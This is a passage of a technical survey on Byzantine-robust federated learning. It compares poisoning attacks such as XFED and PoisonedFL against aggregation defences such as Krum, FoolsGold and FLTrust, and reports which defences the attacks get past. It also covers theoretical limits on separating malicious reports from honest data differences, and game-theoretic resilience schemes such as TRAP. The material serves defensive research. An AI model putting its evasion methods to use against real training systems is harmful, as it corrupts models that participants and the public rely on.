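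The other attack comes from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019). As Mouri and colleagues describe it, every malicious machine sends the same report, which differs slightly from the honest average in each parameter but stays within the spread of the honest reports. When they ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the machines malicious, accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points with the median and by 22.4 with Multi-Krum.

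Identical reports have an advantage against Krum because they are close neighbours of one another, but the advantage may be small. In the earlier example with seven machines, two malicious machines made Krum output 0.8 by both reporting 0.8. Suppose instead that the two can't communicate, that their honest reports would have been 0.95 and 1.05, and that each subtracts 0.2. They send 0.75 and 0.85. The honest 0.8 and the malicious 0.85 tie for the lowest Krum score, so the attackers lose at most 0.05 of their effect.

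Later defences use past rounds to reduce the noise that conceals such reports. A machine that reports momentum sends a running average of its gradients, for example 90 per cent of its previous average plus 10 per cent of its new gradient. This cuts independent noise to about 23 per cent of its original size, while a steady signal keeps its full strength. In tests by Ergisi and colleagues, the median withstood an attack of this kind only with momentum.

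Attackers can also coordinate over time. In PoisonedFL, fake machines push in the same direction throughout training, so that their false updates in different rounds don't cancel. In tests by Mouri and colleagues, this attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38.2 points with the median, more than any other attack they tried, but by only 3.5 points with Multi-Krum. A single machine can coordinate its own updates in this way.

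### Attackers who never communicate

In XFED, Mouri and colleagues' attack designed to work without communication, each malicious machine starts from its own honest report and pushes it backwards. It uses the changes in the shared model over past rounds to estimate how far it can safely go. It has no information about the server's defence or the other machines' reports.

XFED was tested on six datasets and compared with six other attacks, including PoisonedFL and the one from *A Little Is Enough*. In each of those six attacks, one attacker controls the malicious machines together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 20 per cent of machines were malicious. For each defence, it compares the stronger version of XFED with whichever of the other attacks did the most damage.

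| Defence | Digits: XFED | Digits: best rival | CIFAR-10: XFED | CIFAR-10: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 13.7 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 63.2 | 20.1 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 17.2 |
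| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 4.5 | 53.6 | 52.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

Mouri and colleagues claim that XFED outperforms the six rivals and gets past eight defences. The table supports this for the four defences from Clipped Clustering to FLAME, which discard suspicious reports and combine the rest. A false report that passes such a filter counts in full, whereas the median and the trimmed mean limit its effect on each parameter. Against those two rules, a coordinated rival did more damage than XFED on both datasets.

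Small differences in the table, such as the one between 81.4 and 85.2, could be noise. On the digits with plain averaging, XFED's effect ranged from 74.2 to 84.8 points, with no clear trend, when only the number of past rounds that each machine remembered changed. The gap between 81.2 and 25.2 is too large to be noise of this kind.

The large gaps don't show that not communicating is an advantage either, because XFED also differs from its rivals in the direction and size of its lies. XFED comes in two versions that differ only in direction. Against FLAME on the digits, one did 3.4 points of damage and the other 79.2. Size also made a large difference. Against SignGuard, the damage was 23.5 points with the smallest setting, 81.2 with a moderate one and 4.5 with an extreme one. Mouri and colleagues attribute XFED's success mainly to how well it sets this size. They didn't test a version of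 XFED in which the machines communicate, so their results can't show how much communication would add.

Some of the rival attacks also relied on more knowledge than others. The strongest attack on the trimmed mean, for example, was tailored to that rule, so its lead over XFED may come from this knowledge rather than from coordination.

The results show that a defender can't rely on attackers needing to communicate. They also expose a weakness in detectors that look for copies, such as FoolsGold. On the digits, FoolsGold limited the damage from every coordinated rival to less than 5 points, while XFED, whose machines send different reports because they start from different data, did 36.1 points of damage. But on CIFAR-10, one coordinated attack did almost as much damage as XFED, and on three other datasets FoolsGold held XFED to about 10 points or less.

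FLTrust was the most consistent defence. Its server computes a reference gradient from a small set of trusted data and compares each report with that gradient, so it doesn't matter whether the malicious reports resemble one another.

### When the plan comes first

Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive if the machines share no information while they prepare their reports. Anything the machines had before the round, including the attack program, counts as prior knowledge and is allowed. In their scenario, one person writes malware that infects many phones, and each copy acts independently once its phone joins the training.

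For the server's purposes, these machines are still a coalition, because one player chose all their reports by writing a rule in advance instead of sending orders each round. Such a rule was all the malicious members needed in the majority vote, and one prior instruction gave them full control of the odd-or-even vote. Machines described as "non-collusive" can therefore still work together, because the term refers only to how they communicate.

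A plan made in advance can be harder to detect and disrupt than live communication. Defenders can often detect messages between infected devices, or shut down the computer that sends the orders. If every copy of the malware contains the plan, there are no messages to detect, and finding some copies doesn't stop the rest. The training server also helps to synchronise the machines, because it sends them all the same new model each round. Machines that react to that model in the same way can change their behaviour together without any contact.

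A plan can't supply information that appears only during training, such as how many allies are taking part in the current round. In one of the simulations by Mouri and colleagues, the server picked 100 of 10,000 machines each round. With 20 per cent of the machines malicious, a round would include 20 malicious machines on average, but the number would usually be between about 12 and 28. XFED worked in this setting because its machines don't need this number. Against SignGuard, it caused a loss of 22.5 points when 5 per cent of the machines were malicious and about 73 points when 20 per cent were.

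Communication also lets malicious machines pool their data. If 20 of them average their honest reports, the noise falls to about 22 per cent of that in a single report, so they can better estimate what the honest machines will send. Pooling should help most when every machine holds unusual data, but Mouri and colleagues found that XFED did about the same damage on the digits however unequal the data was, so a machine's own data may be enough for the estimate.

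### Allies who get in each other's way

When the server adds up the reports, attackers who don't know about one another can miss a target they all share. Suppose a parameter is at 0, and each attacker always sends the change that would move it to 1. A single attacker succeeds in one round. Two attackers each send a change of 1, so the parameter goes to 2. Each then sends −1, and it returns to 0. With three attackers, it goes to 3, then −3, then 9, moving further from the target each time. If they knew there were three of them, each could send a third of the change, and the parameter would go straight to 1.

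The same overshooting helps explain why training collapsed when all five participants in the experiments by Alipour and Amiri acted as dictators. When five dictators each correct the whole error, the total correction is five times too large. If their targets hardly moved, the error would grow about fourfold every round. The dictators also wanted different models, but agreement alone would not have prevented the collapse. Taking the median of the reports would avoid the overshooting, because it doesn't add them together.

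Dictators who form an alliance avoid the problem by dividing the correction among themselves and exchanging gradients. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on the data of three of the five participants. In the second row, each figure comes from a separate run in which that participant was the only dictator.

| | Digits: 2 | Digits: 3 | Digits: 4 | Photographs: 2 | Photographs: 3 | Photographs: 4 |
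|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 79.3 | 66.8 | 88.1 | 12.5 | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| Sole dictator | 93.9 | 97.4 | 98.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| 2 and 3 allied | 88.2 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 35.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 allied | 84.9 | 80.2 | 94.2 | 18.4 | 40.0 | 46.1 |

Every ally did better than under honest training and worse than as sole dictator. Participant 2's accuracy on the photographs fell from 65.2 per cent alone to 35.1 with one ally and 18.4 with two, although these figures varied widely over five runs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points for the alliance of two. The decline makes sense because an alliance gains by erasing other participants' contributions, and a larger alliance has fewer of them to erase, until an alliance of all five would be the same as honest training.

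Participant 2 therefore gains about 23 points by allying with participant 3, and could gain another 30 by betraying participant 3. As in the earlier betrayal experiment, participant 2 would have to send the differences accumulated over many rounds in a single report, so a server that capped the length of reports would probably protect participant 3 too.

Alipour and Amiri found that a cap stopped a lone dictator, but two allies still reduced the model's accuracy on the other participants' digits to between 0 and 11 per cent. The allies also did worse on their own digits, with accuracies of 65.4 and 51.3 per cent, compared with 79.3 and 66.8 if everyone had been honest. Three allies out of five also ended up below the honest figures on the digits. A cap can therefore remove the motive for an alliance whose members want a good model for themselves, but not for one that wants to ruin the model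 for others.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination either, because a larger alliance also means more malicious participants. Two attackers acting separately would have caused some of the extra damage.

### An experiment that would isolate coordination

To measure what coordination adds, researchers would have to keep the number of malicious machines, their data and their goal of damaging the model fixed, and vary only what the machines share. They could compare four conditions:

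1. Each malicious machine picks its own harmful direction.
2. All the machines run the same program with the same target, but none knows how many others there are.
3. Each machine also knows how many allies are taking part in the round.
4. The machines also exchange their honest reports before they choose their lies.

Comparing the first two conditions would show how much a shared plan adds, and comparing the last two would show how much live communication adds. Researchers would have to adjust the size of the lies separately in each condition, with equal effort, because XFED's results depend so much on that size. They would also need to repeat every run with several random seeds.

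Researchers could express the effect of communication as a number of machines. If 15 machines that communicate do as much damage as 20 that don't, communication adds as much damage as five more machines would. An operator could compare that figure with the cost of keeping five more malicious machines out.

The tests should cover the plain average, the median and Multi-Krum, with and without momentum, and a detector such as FoolsGold. They should also vary how unequal the data is. Live communication will probably add little against the median, because the median depends mainly on which side of the middle a report falls. It could add more against FoolsGold, because machines that see one another's reports can make sure theirs don't match. If it adds little even there, operators have no reason to try to disrupt contact between malicious machines.

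## Telling malice from honest differences in data

Krum rejects reports that are far from the others, while FoolsGold rejects reports that are too similar to each other. Both judge a machine by the values it sends, which works only if honest reports follow a known pattern. Hospitals with different patients can send correct reports that differ greatly, and a malicious player can copy whatever pattern these differences produce.

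### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose four of seven machines report 0, three report 10, and up to three may be malicious. If the three that report 10 are malicious, the honest average is 0. If three of the machines that report 0 are malicious instead, the honest reports are 0, 10, 10 and 10, with an average of 7.5.

The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. An answer of 3.75 is off by 3.75 in both cases, and any other answer is off by more in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 7.5. The median is 0, which is correct in the first case but leaves out three of the four honest machines in the second.

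Watching the machines for longer doesn't help either, because a player can make its three machines behave in every round as honest machines with that data would.

More generally, suppose that n − f machines report 0 and f report D. The honest average is 0 if the f outliers are malicious, and fD/(n − f) if f of the other machines are. Any rule is therefore wrong in one case by at least

fD / (2(n − f))

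With 100 machines and D = 10, this error is 0.56 if ten machines may be malicious and 2.1 if 30 may be. Adding machines doesn't reduce the error if the malicious share stays the same. To reduce it, the designer has to lower that share or have reason to believe that honest reports are close together. For example, if honest reports never differed by more than 1, the server could rule out the second case.

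### When different data lead to the same answer

Machines can hold different data and still agree on the best model. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) identify when a server can find the model with the lowest total error for the honest machines, even if f of the n machines are malicious. For convex, differentiable errors, the server can do this if and only if any n − 2f honest machines have the same best models as all the honest machines together. Gupta and Vaidya call this condition 2f-redundancy.

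For example, suppose that five machines are helping a server find two numbers, a and b, whose correct values are 2 and 1. Four of the machines are honest, and each has different data. The first reports that a = 2, the second that b = 1, the third that a + b = 3 and the fourth that a − b = 1. The fifth machine is malicious and reports that a + 2b = 10. The correct answer satisfies four of the five equations. Any two honest equations determine the correct answer, so a wrong answer can satisfy at most one of them, plus the malicious one. The server can therefore find the correct answer by choosing the one that satisfies the most equations.

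The proof that redundancy is necessary uses the same kind of ambiguity as the example with seven machines. Suppose a method always works and returns the model x when all n machines are honest. If machine i is malicious but sends the same reports, the server must return x again. So x minimises the total error both with and without machine i. Both totals have zero slope at x, so their difference, which is machine i's own error, has zero slope there too. The same argument applies to every machine, so x must be the best model for each of them.

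Hospitals with different kinds of patients will rarely meet this condition exactly. The condition is also strict when f is large. With seven machines and f = 3, n − 2f is 1, so each machine would need enough data to find the answer alone and would have much less reason to join the others.

A designer can create redundancy by giving machines overlapping data, but not if the data is private. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya point out in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) that noise also makes exact redundancy hard to achieve, so they study an approximate version, in which leaving out machines may move the best model by a small distance ε. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a deterministic method can get close to the best model if and only if this approximate redundancy holds, and that ε also determines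 how close.

Gupta and Vaidya also give a weaker guarantee that needs no redundancy, provided errors are never negative and malicious machines are a minority. If f machines are malicious, the server can find a model whose total error on the honest machines, leaving out up to f of them, is no more than the lowest total error any model could achieve on all of them. With seven machines and f = 3, this guarantee covers only one of the four honest machines.

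### How far the breakdown point falls

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the differences between honest machines with two numbers, G and B. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest machine i and ḡ is the average honest gradient, then for every possible model

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

G covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, where ḡ is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows as the model gets further from it. Suppose a model has one parameter, x. If half the honest machines have the error ½(x − 1)² and half have ½(x + 1)², their gradients are x − 1 and x + 1. The average is x and the variance is always 1, so G = 1 and B = 0. If instead half have the error x² and the other half have a constant error, the gradients are 2x and 0. The average is again x, but the variance is x², so G = 0 and B = 1.

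Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the malicious share is below

1 / (2 + B²)

This is one half if B = 0, one third if B = 1, and one sixth if B = 2.

The second example shows where the formula comes from. The server needs the honest machines with informative data about a parameter to outnumber the malicious machines. In this example, only half the honest machines have informative data about x. If 34 of 100 machines are malicious, only 33 of the 66 honest ones are informative, which is too few. In the corresponding example at B = 2, one in five honest machines is informative. If 17 of 100 machines are malicious, about 16.6 of the 83 honest ones are informative, which is again too few.

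Below the breakdown point, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is

(G² / 8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the error surface curves. The table gives the value of the second factor for 100 machines.

| Malicious machines | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.0 | No limit on the error |

Existing rules may fail at lower values of B. The convergence proof of Allouah and colleagues requires κB² < 1, where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. With ten malicious machines out of 100, the best possible coefficient is 0.125, which would allow B to be as high as 2.8. MultiKrum's coefficient has a proven upper limit of 2.6, which allows B to be only about 0.62.

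In another experiment, ten honest machines helped train a simple model to recognize handwritten digits. Each held images of only one digit, and the malicious machines reversed their gradients. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median failed once more than a quarter of the machines were malicious, even though the server mixed the reports before applying each rule.

A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B = 1.4, but the researchers didn't establish that B had this value. In a related calculation, they estimated G and B from 101 models on a straight line between the best model and a remote one. They considered only values of B for which the malicious share was at or below the breakdown point, so the estimate can't test whether the formula predicts the failure. The experiment does show that common rules can fail when the malicious share is well below one half,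 even against a simple attack.

### When no server is trusted

Without a trusted server, machines also have to agree with one another, and a malicious machine can send each of them a different message. Gupta and Vaidya note that methods designed for a server also work between peers if fewer than a third of the machines are malicious and every machine can contact every other. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) confirms that an exact answer still requires redundancy.

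*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) considers a harder case, in which the attacker can also delay messages for any length of time. It proves that learning is then equivalent to a simpler task, averaging agreement, in which each honest machine starts with a vector and they must all finish with nearly the same one. The average of their final vectors can differ from the average of their initial vectors by at most C times the largest distance between any two initial vectors, so a smaller C means a more accurate result.

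No method can tell malice from honest differences in data if a third or more of the machines are malicious. Suppose there are three machines. A is honest and starts with 0, B is honest and starts with 10, and C is malicious. C tells A that it has 0 and tells B that it has 10, while the messages between A and B are delayed. A can't wait for B, because B might be malicious and never reply. From what A has received, A and C could both be honest and have started with 0, so A has to settle on 0. B settles on 10 for the same reason, and the two honest machines never agree.

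Delays also increase the error when fewer machines are malicious. Suppose 100 machines include ten malicious ones, 70 honest ones that hold 0 and 20 honest ones that hold 10. The attacker delays the messages of ten of those 20 and reports 0 from its own machines. Everyone else receives 80 zeros and ten 10s. The same messages could arrive if every honest machine held 0 and the attacker sent the 10s, so the answer has to be 0. The true honest average is 2.2, so this answer is off by 2.2. If messages always arrived on time, the corresponding unavoidable error would be 1.1.

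El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two methods, each close to one of these limits. The first averages the group of vectors that lie closest together, which requires the slow search that Krum was designed to avoid. It is nearly as accurate as possible when malicious machines are rare, but it needs n ≥ 6f + 1. The second uses a trimmed mean and a broadcast procedure that stops a machine from sending conflicting messages to different peers. It needs only n ≥ 3f + 1 but has a much looser error bound. With 100 machines, the first method tolerates up to 16 malicious ones and the second up to 33.

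### Which honest participants lose influence

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested robust rules on medical data already divided among real institutions. One task was to classify skin lesions using images from six centres. The largest, centre 0, held 53.4 per cent of the images. Malkani compared each attack with two controls, one in which nobody attacked and one in which the attacking centre was absent. The difference between the controls is the accuracy the model loses without that centre's honest data, and any further loss is damage from the attack.

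The table gives results for the skin images when every centre counts equally. Accuracy is the average over lesion types. An influence of 1 would mean centre 0 had one sixth of the total. The last two columns show the points lost when centre 0 attacked.

| Rule | Accuracy, nobody attacks | Influence of centre 0 | Lost with its honest data | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6 | 1.00 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
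| Median | 44.3 | 0.48 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 0.63 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 0.43 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 2.9 |

The robust rules limited the attack, but most of them also gave the largest centre less influence when it was honest. Krum gave it none and reached only 23.2 per cent. In a second task, predicting heart disease, the rules instead gave less influence to the smallest of four hospitals, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data. The rules exclude whichever participant sends the most unusual reports, which may be the one with the most data.

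In the heart study, one attack stayed within the normal spread of honest reports. It barely affected the worst-served honest hospital when the reports were averaged, but reduced that hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points when the median was used. A robust rule such as the median can therefore make an attack worse for a particular hospital. Malkani's models were simple and some test sets were tiny (the Swiss one had only 16 patients), so the figures for individual hospitals may not carry over to other projects.

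A median that weighted each centre by the size of its data, which may seem fairer, let centre 0 decide the result alone. When centre 0 attacked, the model lost 25.1 points beyond what it lost from missing that centre's honest data. An honest majority of centres therefore gives no protection if the rule weights centres by their number of images.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied a training method that gives a machine more influence when the model performs badly on its data. Each machine multiplies its gradient by its current error before sending it to the server. A machine with an error of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 sends 2, and so does one with an error of 1 and a gradient of 2. The server therefore can't tell from the length of a report whether the model performs badly on that machine's data or the machine is exaggerating.

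One study measured how often filters rejected the fifth of honest reports with the highest errors. H-nobs, which rejects long reports, discarded 22 to 36 per cent of them, depending on the task, and 70 to 92 per cent of them under the worst attack for each task. Across all attacks, it caught only 61 to 69 per cent of malicious reports. Another filter, BOBA, discarded at most 6 per cent of these honest reports but caught only 14 to 37 per cent of the malicious ones.

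Setting f too high also harms unusual participants. Sun and colleagues configured their own filter for four malicious machines, then reduced the true number from four to zero. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but the influence that honest machines kept in the worst case fell from 84 to 61 per cent of what the fairness rule was meant to give them. They used only one random seed, but the result makes sense because a server that must reject four reports will reject honest ones if none are malicious.

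### Mixing the reports first

One remedy is to make the reports more alike before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, put the reports into random groups, average each group and apply the rule to the averages. Averaging partly cancels honest differences, but one malicious report can spoil its whole group. With 100 machines, 20 of them malicious, groups of two produce 50 averages. Up to 20 may be spoiled, which would raise the malicious share from 20 to 40 per cent. *Fixing by Mixing* also shows that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all, which gives an attacker some rounds in which to do most of its damage.

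Small projects have too few members for grouping to work. As Malkani points out, four hospitals can't form enough groups to tolerate even one attacker, and six can form only three pairs.

The alternative in *Fixing by Mixing*, which averages each report with its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours, doesn't depend on chance. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), mixing can also lower a rule's breakdown point, and the nearest-neighbour version improves robustness when the malicious share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which never exceeds one ninth. The proof guarantees an improvement only below that limit, but mixing may still help above it.

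Mixing can't reveal which group of machines is honest. In the example with seven machines, each report of 0 has three identical neighbours and stays at 0. Each report of 10 becomes the average of three 10s and one 0, which is 7.5. The median is still 0.

### Trusted reference data

Another remedy is to compare each report with a gradient computed from trusted data, as FLTrust does. FLTrust did less well in tests by Sun and colleagues than in those by Mouri and colleagues. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 81.3 per cent without an attack to 43.8 per cent under the most damaging of seven attacks.

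Sun and colleagues propose FUSE, a method that uses 20 trusted examples of each class. The server computes one gradient per class and finds the mixture of these gradients that best matches each machine's report. It first rejects reports that need an implausibly large mixture, then those that no mixture fits well. A machine with an unusual share of cats and dogs passes because its gradient is still a mixture of the cat and dog gradients. FUSE rejected at most 10 per cent of the honest reports with the highest errors and caught at least 86 per cent of the malicious ones. Its accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10 was 73.9 per cent.

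These averages include a failure on a set of news articles, where FUSE caught none of the malicious reports under one attack and, in its worst case, rejected 68 per cent of the honest reports with the highest errors. An attacker who knew the method and sent only plausible mixtures reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4 to 65.6 per cent.

Whoever chooses the reference data decides which differences count as normal. FUSE assumes that machines hold different proportions of each class but that examples within a class come from the same source everywhere. If one hospital's scanner makes tumours look different, that hospital's correct gradient may not fit any mixture of the classes in the reference data. The operator can add examples from that scanner only if it knows about the problem and the hospital is allowed to share them.

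### A model for each participant

Machines that need different models don't have to share one. In one form of personalised learning that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe, machine j trains its own model xⱼ to minimise

fⱼ(xⱼ) + (λ/2)‖xⱼ − θ‖²

Here fⱼ is machine j's error on its own data, θ is a shared model, and λ sets how strongly the personal model is pulled toward the shared one. Suppose a machine's own error is ½(x − 10)² and the shared model is at 0. With λ = ¼, the machine's personal model ends up at 8, much closer to the error-minimizing value of 10 than a shared model that leaves the machine out.

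Personal models also reduce the harm from an attack. An error in θ moves the personal model only λ/(1 + λ) as far, which is one fifth here. But the same factor reduces the benefit of other participants' data. A small hospital that can't train a good model alone needs a large λ, which leaves it almost as exposed as it would be without a personal model. The participants must still agree on θ, so the limits on malicious machines apply to that part of the training. Personal models also don't help if the project aims to produce a single model for the public.

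### Measuring how different honest machines are

The worst-case view needs limits on both f and the differences between honest participants, and the game of coding needs the limit Δ on honest errors. Under the incentive view, participants have a reason to misreport because their data differs, so the operator doesn't try to separate malicious participants from honest ones. The medians it uses can still leave out the same minorities. Verification avoids the problem only when the data is public, because a checker can't tell an unusual patient population from an invented one when the data is private.

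An operator could check which of these assumptions holds by auditing the members of a real project and recording their individual gradients over many rounds. For each round, it would plot the variance between members against the squared length of the average gradient. It would then draw a straight line above all the points, whose height at zero estimates G² and whose slope estimates B². Six hospitals can tolerate one attacker only if B is below 2, and ten banks can tolerate two only if B is below about 1.7. The operator should want an estimate well below these limits, because it would cover only the models that training passed through.

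The operator should also retrain the model without each possible group of f owners. If the best model hardly changes, the data is redundant enough for a robust rule to work well. Malkani's skin centres would fail this test, because even an average weighted by data size lost 15.9 points without centre 0. Finally, the operator should run the planned rule on the audited members alone and count how often it discards each one's reports. Every rejection in that test is a mistake, so the count would show which members' reports the rule wrongly discards most often.

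## Whether a malicious player responds to rewards

When a server can't tell a malicious report from an honest one computed on unusual data, its operator can still try to make malice unprofitable. The game of coding pays only for accepted rounds, and the schemes for strategic participants charge for exaggeration. Both work only if players care about the money, and on the worst-case view a designer can't rely on that.

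Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, trace the disagreement to two research traditions. Security researchers study adversaries who want to break a system, usually without stating how much the adversaries value success. Game theorists study agents who put a value on every outcome and choose the best one. Such an agent will act like a security researcher's adversary if it values success enough, since an agent who values the damage at a billion dollars will ignore a reward of a thousand. Aumann and Lindell describe a case in between, the covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody will notice. A hospital that fears for its reputation might behave this way, so a good chance of detection could deter it even if payments couldn't.

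### Greedy players and saboteurs

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern defined terms that cover both kinds of player. Halpern explains them with two small games in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008). Both examples start from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

In the first game, every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoff by switching together. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players gains by departing from it, so everyone choosing 0 is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

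In the second game, each player in a group chooses whether to stay and bargain or leave. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. Yet if even one player leaves anyway, out of spite or because of a broken connection, all the players who stay get nothing.

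A set of strategies is t-immune if the players who follow it are no worse off when up to t others depart from it. A set that is both k-resilient and t-immune is called (k, t)-robust, and it withstands k greedy players and t saboteurs. Staying at the bargaining table isn't even 1-immune. The acceptance rule in the game of coding has the same weakness, since a single absurd report makes everyone lose the round.

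*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) suggests thinking of saboteurs as rational players whose utilities the designer doesn't know. Players with unknown utilities can also be more helpful than the designer expects. Halpern's example is Gnutella, a file-sharing network where sharing used bandwidth and risked a lawsuit. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, as a designer would expect of selfish players, but the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

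### When a robust equilibrium exists

Many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium beyond the ordinary Nash case of k = 1 and t = 0. A mediator, a third party whom everyone trusts, can make one possible. For example, the Byzantine generals could agree easily if their commander gave his order to a mediator, who then passed it on to everyone else.

Abraham and colleagues show when players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. The table gives their conditions and the smallest group that satisfies each. In the last three rows, a player may gain a tiny amount by deviating.

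| What the players have | Condition | 3 greedy players, 1 saboteur | 1 greedy player, 3 saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 13 | 13 |
| Known utilities and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 10 | 12 |
| A broadcast channel | n > 2k + 2t | 9 | 9 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 7 | 11 |
| Cryptography and a trusted register of keys | n > k + t | 5 | 5 |

Below each threshold, some games exist in which the players can't replace the mediator by that method, although they may manage it in others.

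In the second and fourth rows, a saboteur requires more additional players than a greedy player does. The reason appears in one of the proofs, which treats a greedy player as a Byzantine machine that is afraid of detection. The punishment threatened in the second row, such as stopping the work, would leave every player worse off than in the equilibrium. This threat deters a player who wants to be paid, but a saboteur may want the work to stop.

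A trusted parameter server already acts as a mediator, so these thresholds matter mainly for peer-to-peer learning and replicated servers. But the server still needs a robust rule for combining reports, because a single saboteur can corrupt an average.

### Paying a member to betray the coalition

Saboteurs can also make cheating more tempting for greedy players. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) studies coalitions of both in blockchains, whose participants have to agree on one list of transactions. A coalition that gets two groups of honest participants to accept conflicting lists can spend the same coins twice. In 2020, attackers double-spent about $70,000 in Bitcoin Gold and $5.6 million in Ethereum Classic.

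Suppose four greedy players could steal $1 million this way, or $250,000 each. If two of the four were saboteurs who wanted only the disagreement, they could leave all the money to the other two, who would get $500,000 each.

TRAP offers greedy members a larger reward for exposing the coalition. With ten players, six honest, two greedy and two saboteurs, it works as follows:

1. A decision needs seven signatures. The four coalition members sign one decision with three honest players and a conflicting decision with the other three, so each decision has seven.
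2. Both decisions are still provisional, and the players have to complete another phase to make them final. One greedy member refuses to take part, which leaves each side with six.
3. The same member collects the conflicting signatures, which prove the fraud. It commits to this evidence before revealing it, so that its former allies can't claim the reward first.
4. The honest players settle on one decision, or merge the two. They confiscate the deposits of the exposed members and use them to pay the reward.

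The reward has to exceed $500,000, so if one member betrays the other three, each player's deposit must be more than about $167,000. If both greedy members come forward, the protocol picks one at random for the reward and treats the other as a cheat. Coming forward is still better than staying loyal, because a loyal member would certainly lose its deposit once its partner exposed the coalition.

TRAP works for n players, of whom k are greedy and t are saboteurs, if n is greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t). With 100 players, it can withstand 20 saboteurs and 26 greedy players, whereas an ordinary agreement protocol for such networks tolerates at most 33 cheats of any kind. But with 33 saboteurs, TRAP can't withstand any greedy players. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also claim that it works for seven players, of whom one is greedy and two are saboteurs, but their bound requires more than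 7.5 players in that case.

No protocol can withstand coalitions of a third or more without some reward for betrayal. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) shows that the problem remains even if the faulty machines only stop working. Without a reward for betrayal, agreement among n machines is impossible in general if k + 2t ≥ n, where k is the number of greedy players and t is the number of machines that may crash. In a group of five where two machines may crash, one greedy player is enough to prevent any guarantee of agreement.

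TRAP has two weaknesses against a determined attacker. A saboteur with outside money can add it to the stolen sum and offer the other members of the coalition more than the reward. TRAP also relies on the members having separate interests. If one player owns all four machines in the coalition, that player has no reason to betray it, and any reward would come out of the player's own deposits.

The usual definition of resilience has a similar gap, because it requires only that at least one member of each coalition doesn't gain. Suppose a deviation raises one machine's payoff by 5 and lowers another's by 1. Two separate owners wouldn't both agree to this without a side payment, but a player who owned both machines would gain 4. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also define strong resilience, under which no member of a coalition gains, and this protects against a single owner.

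### What would have to change for learning

These results concern agreement, in which participants either accept the same decision or don't. Training differs in several ways.

A malicious report can do a little harm without stopping the training. In the earlier example with seven machines, two malicious ones moved the median from 1.0 to 0.9, so even the median isn't strictly 2-immune. A definition of immunity for learning would have to allow honest participants a small loss and state how large it may be.

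Cheating is also harder to prove in distributed learning than in TRAP, where two conflicting signatures prove fraud. A false gradient may look just like an honest one. If the training data is public and each machine has published hashes of its work, a betrayer can name the machine and the round, and a referee can repeat the calculation. Such a tip would be valuable because random checks miss most single false reports. If the data is private, the referee can't confirm the tip.

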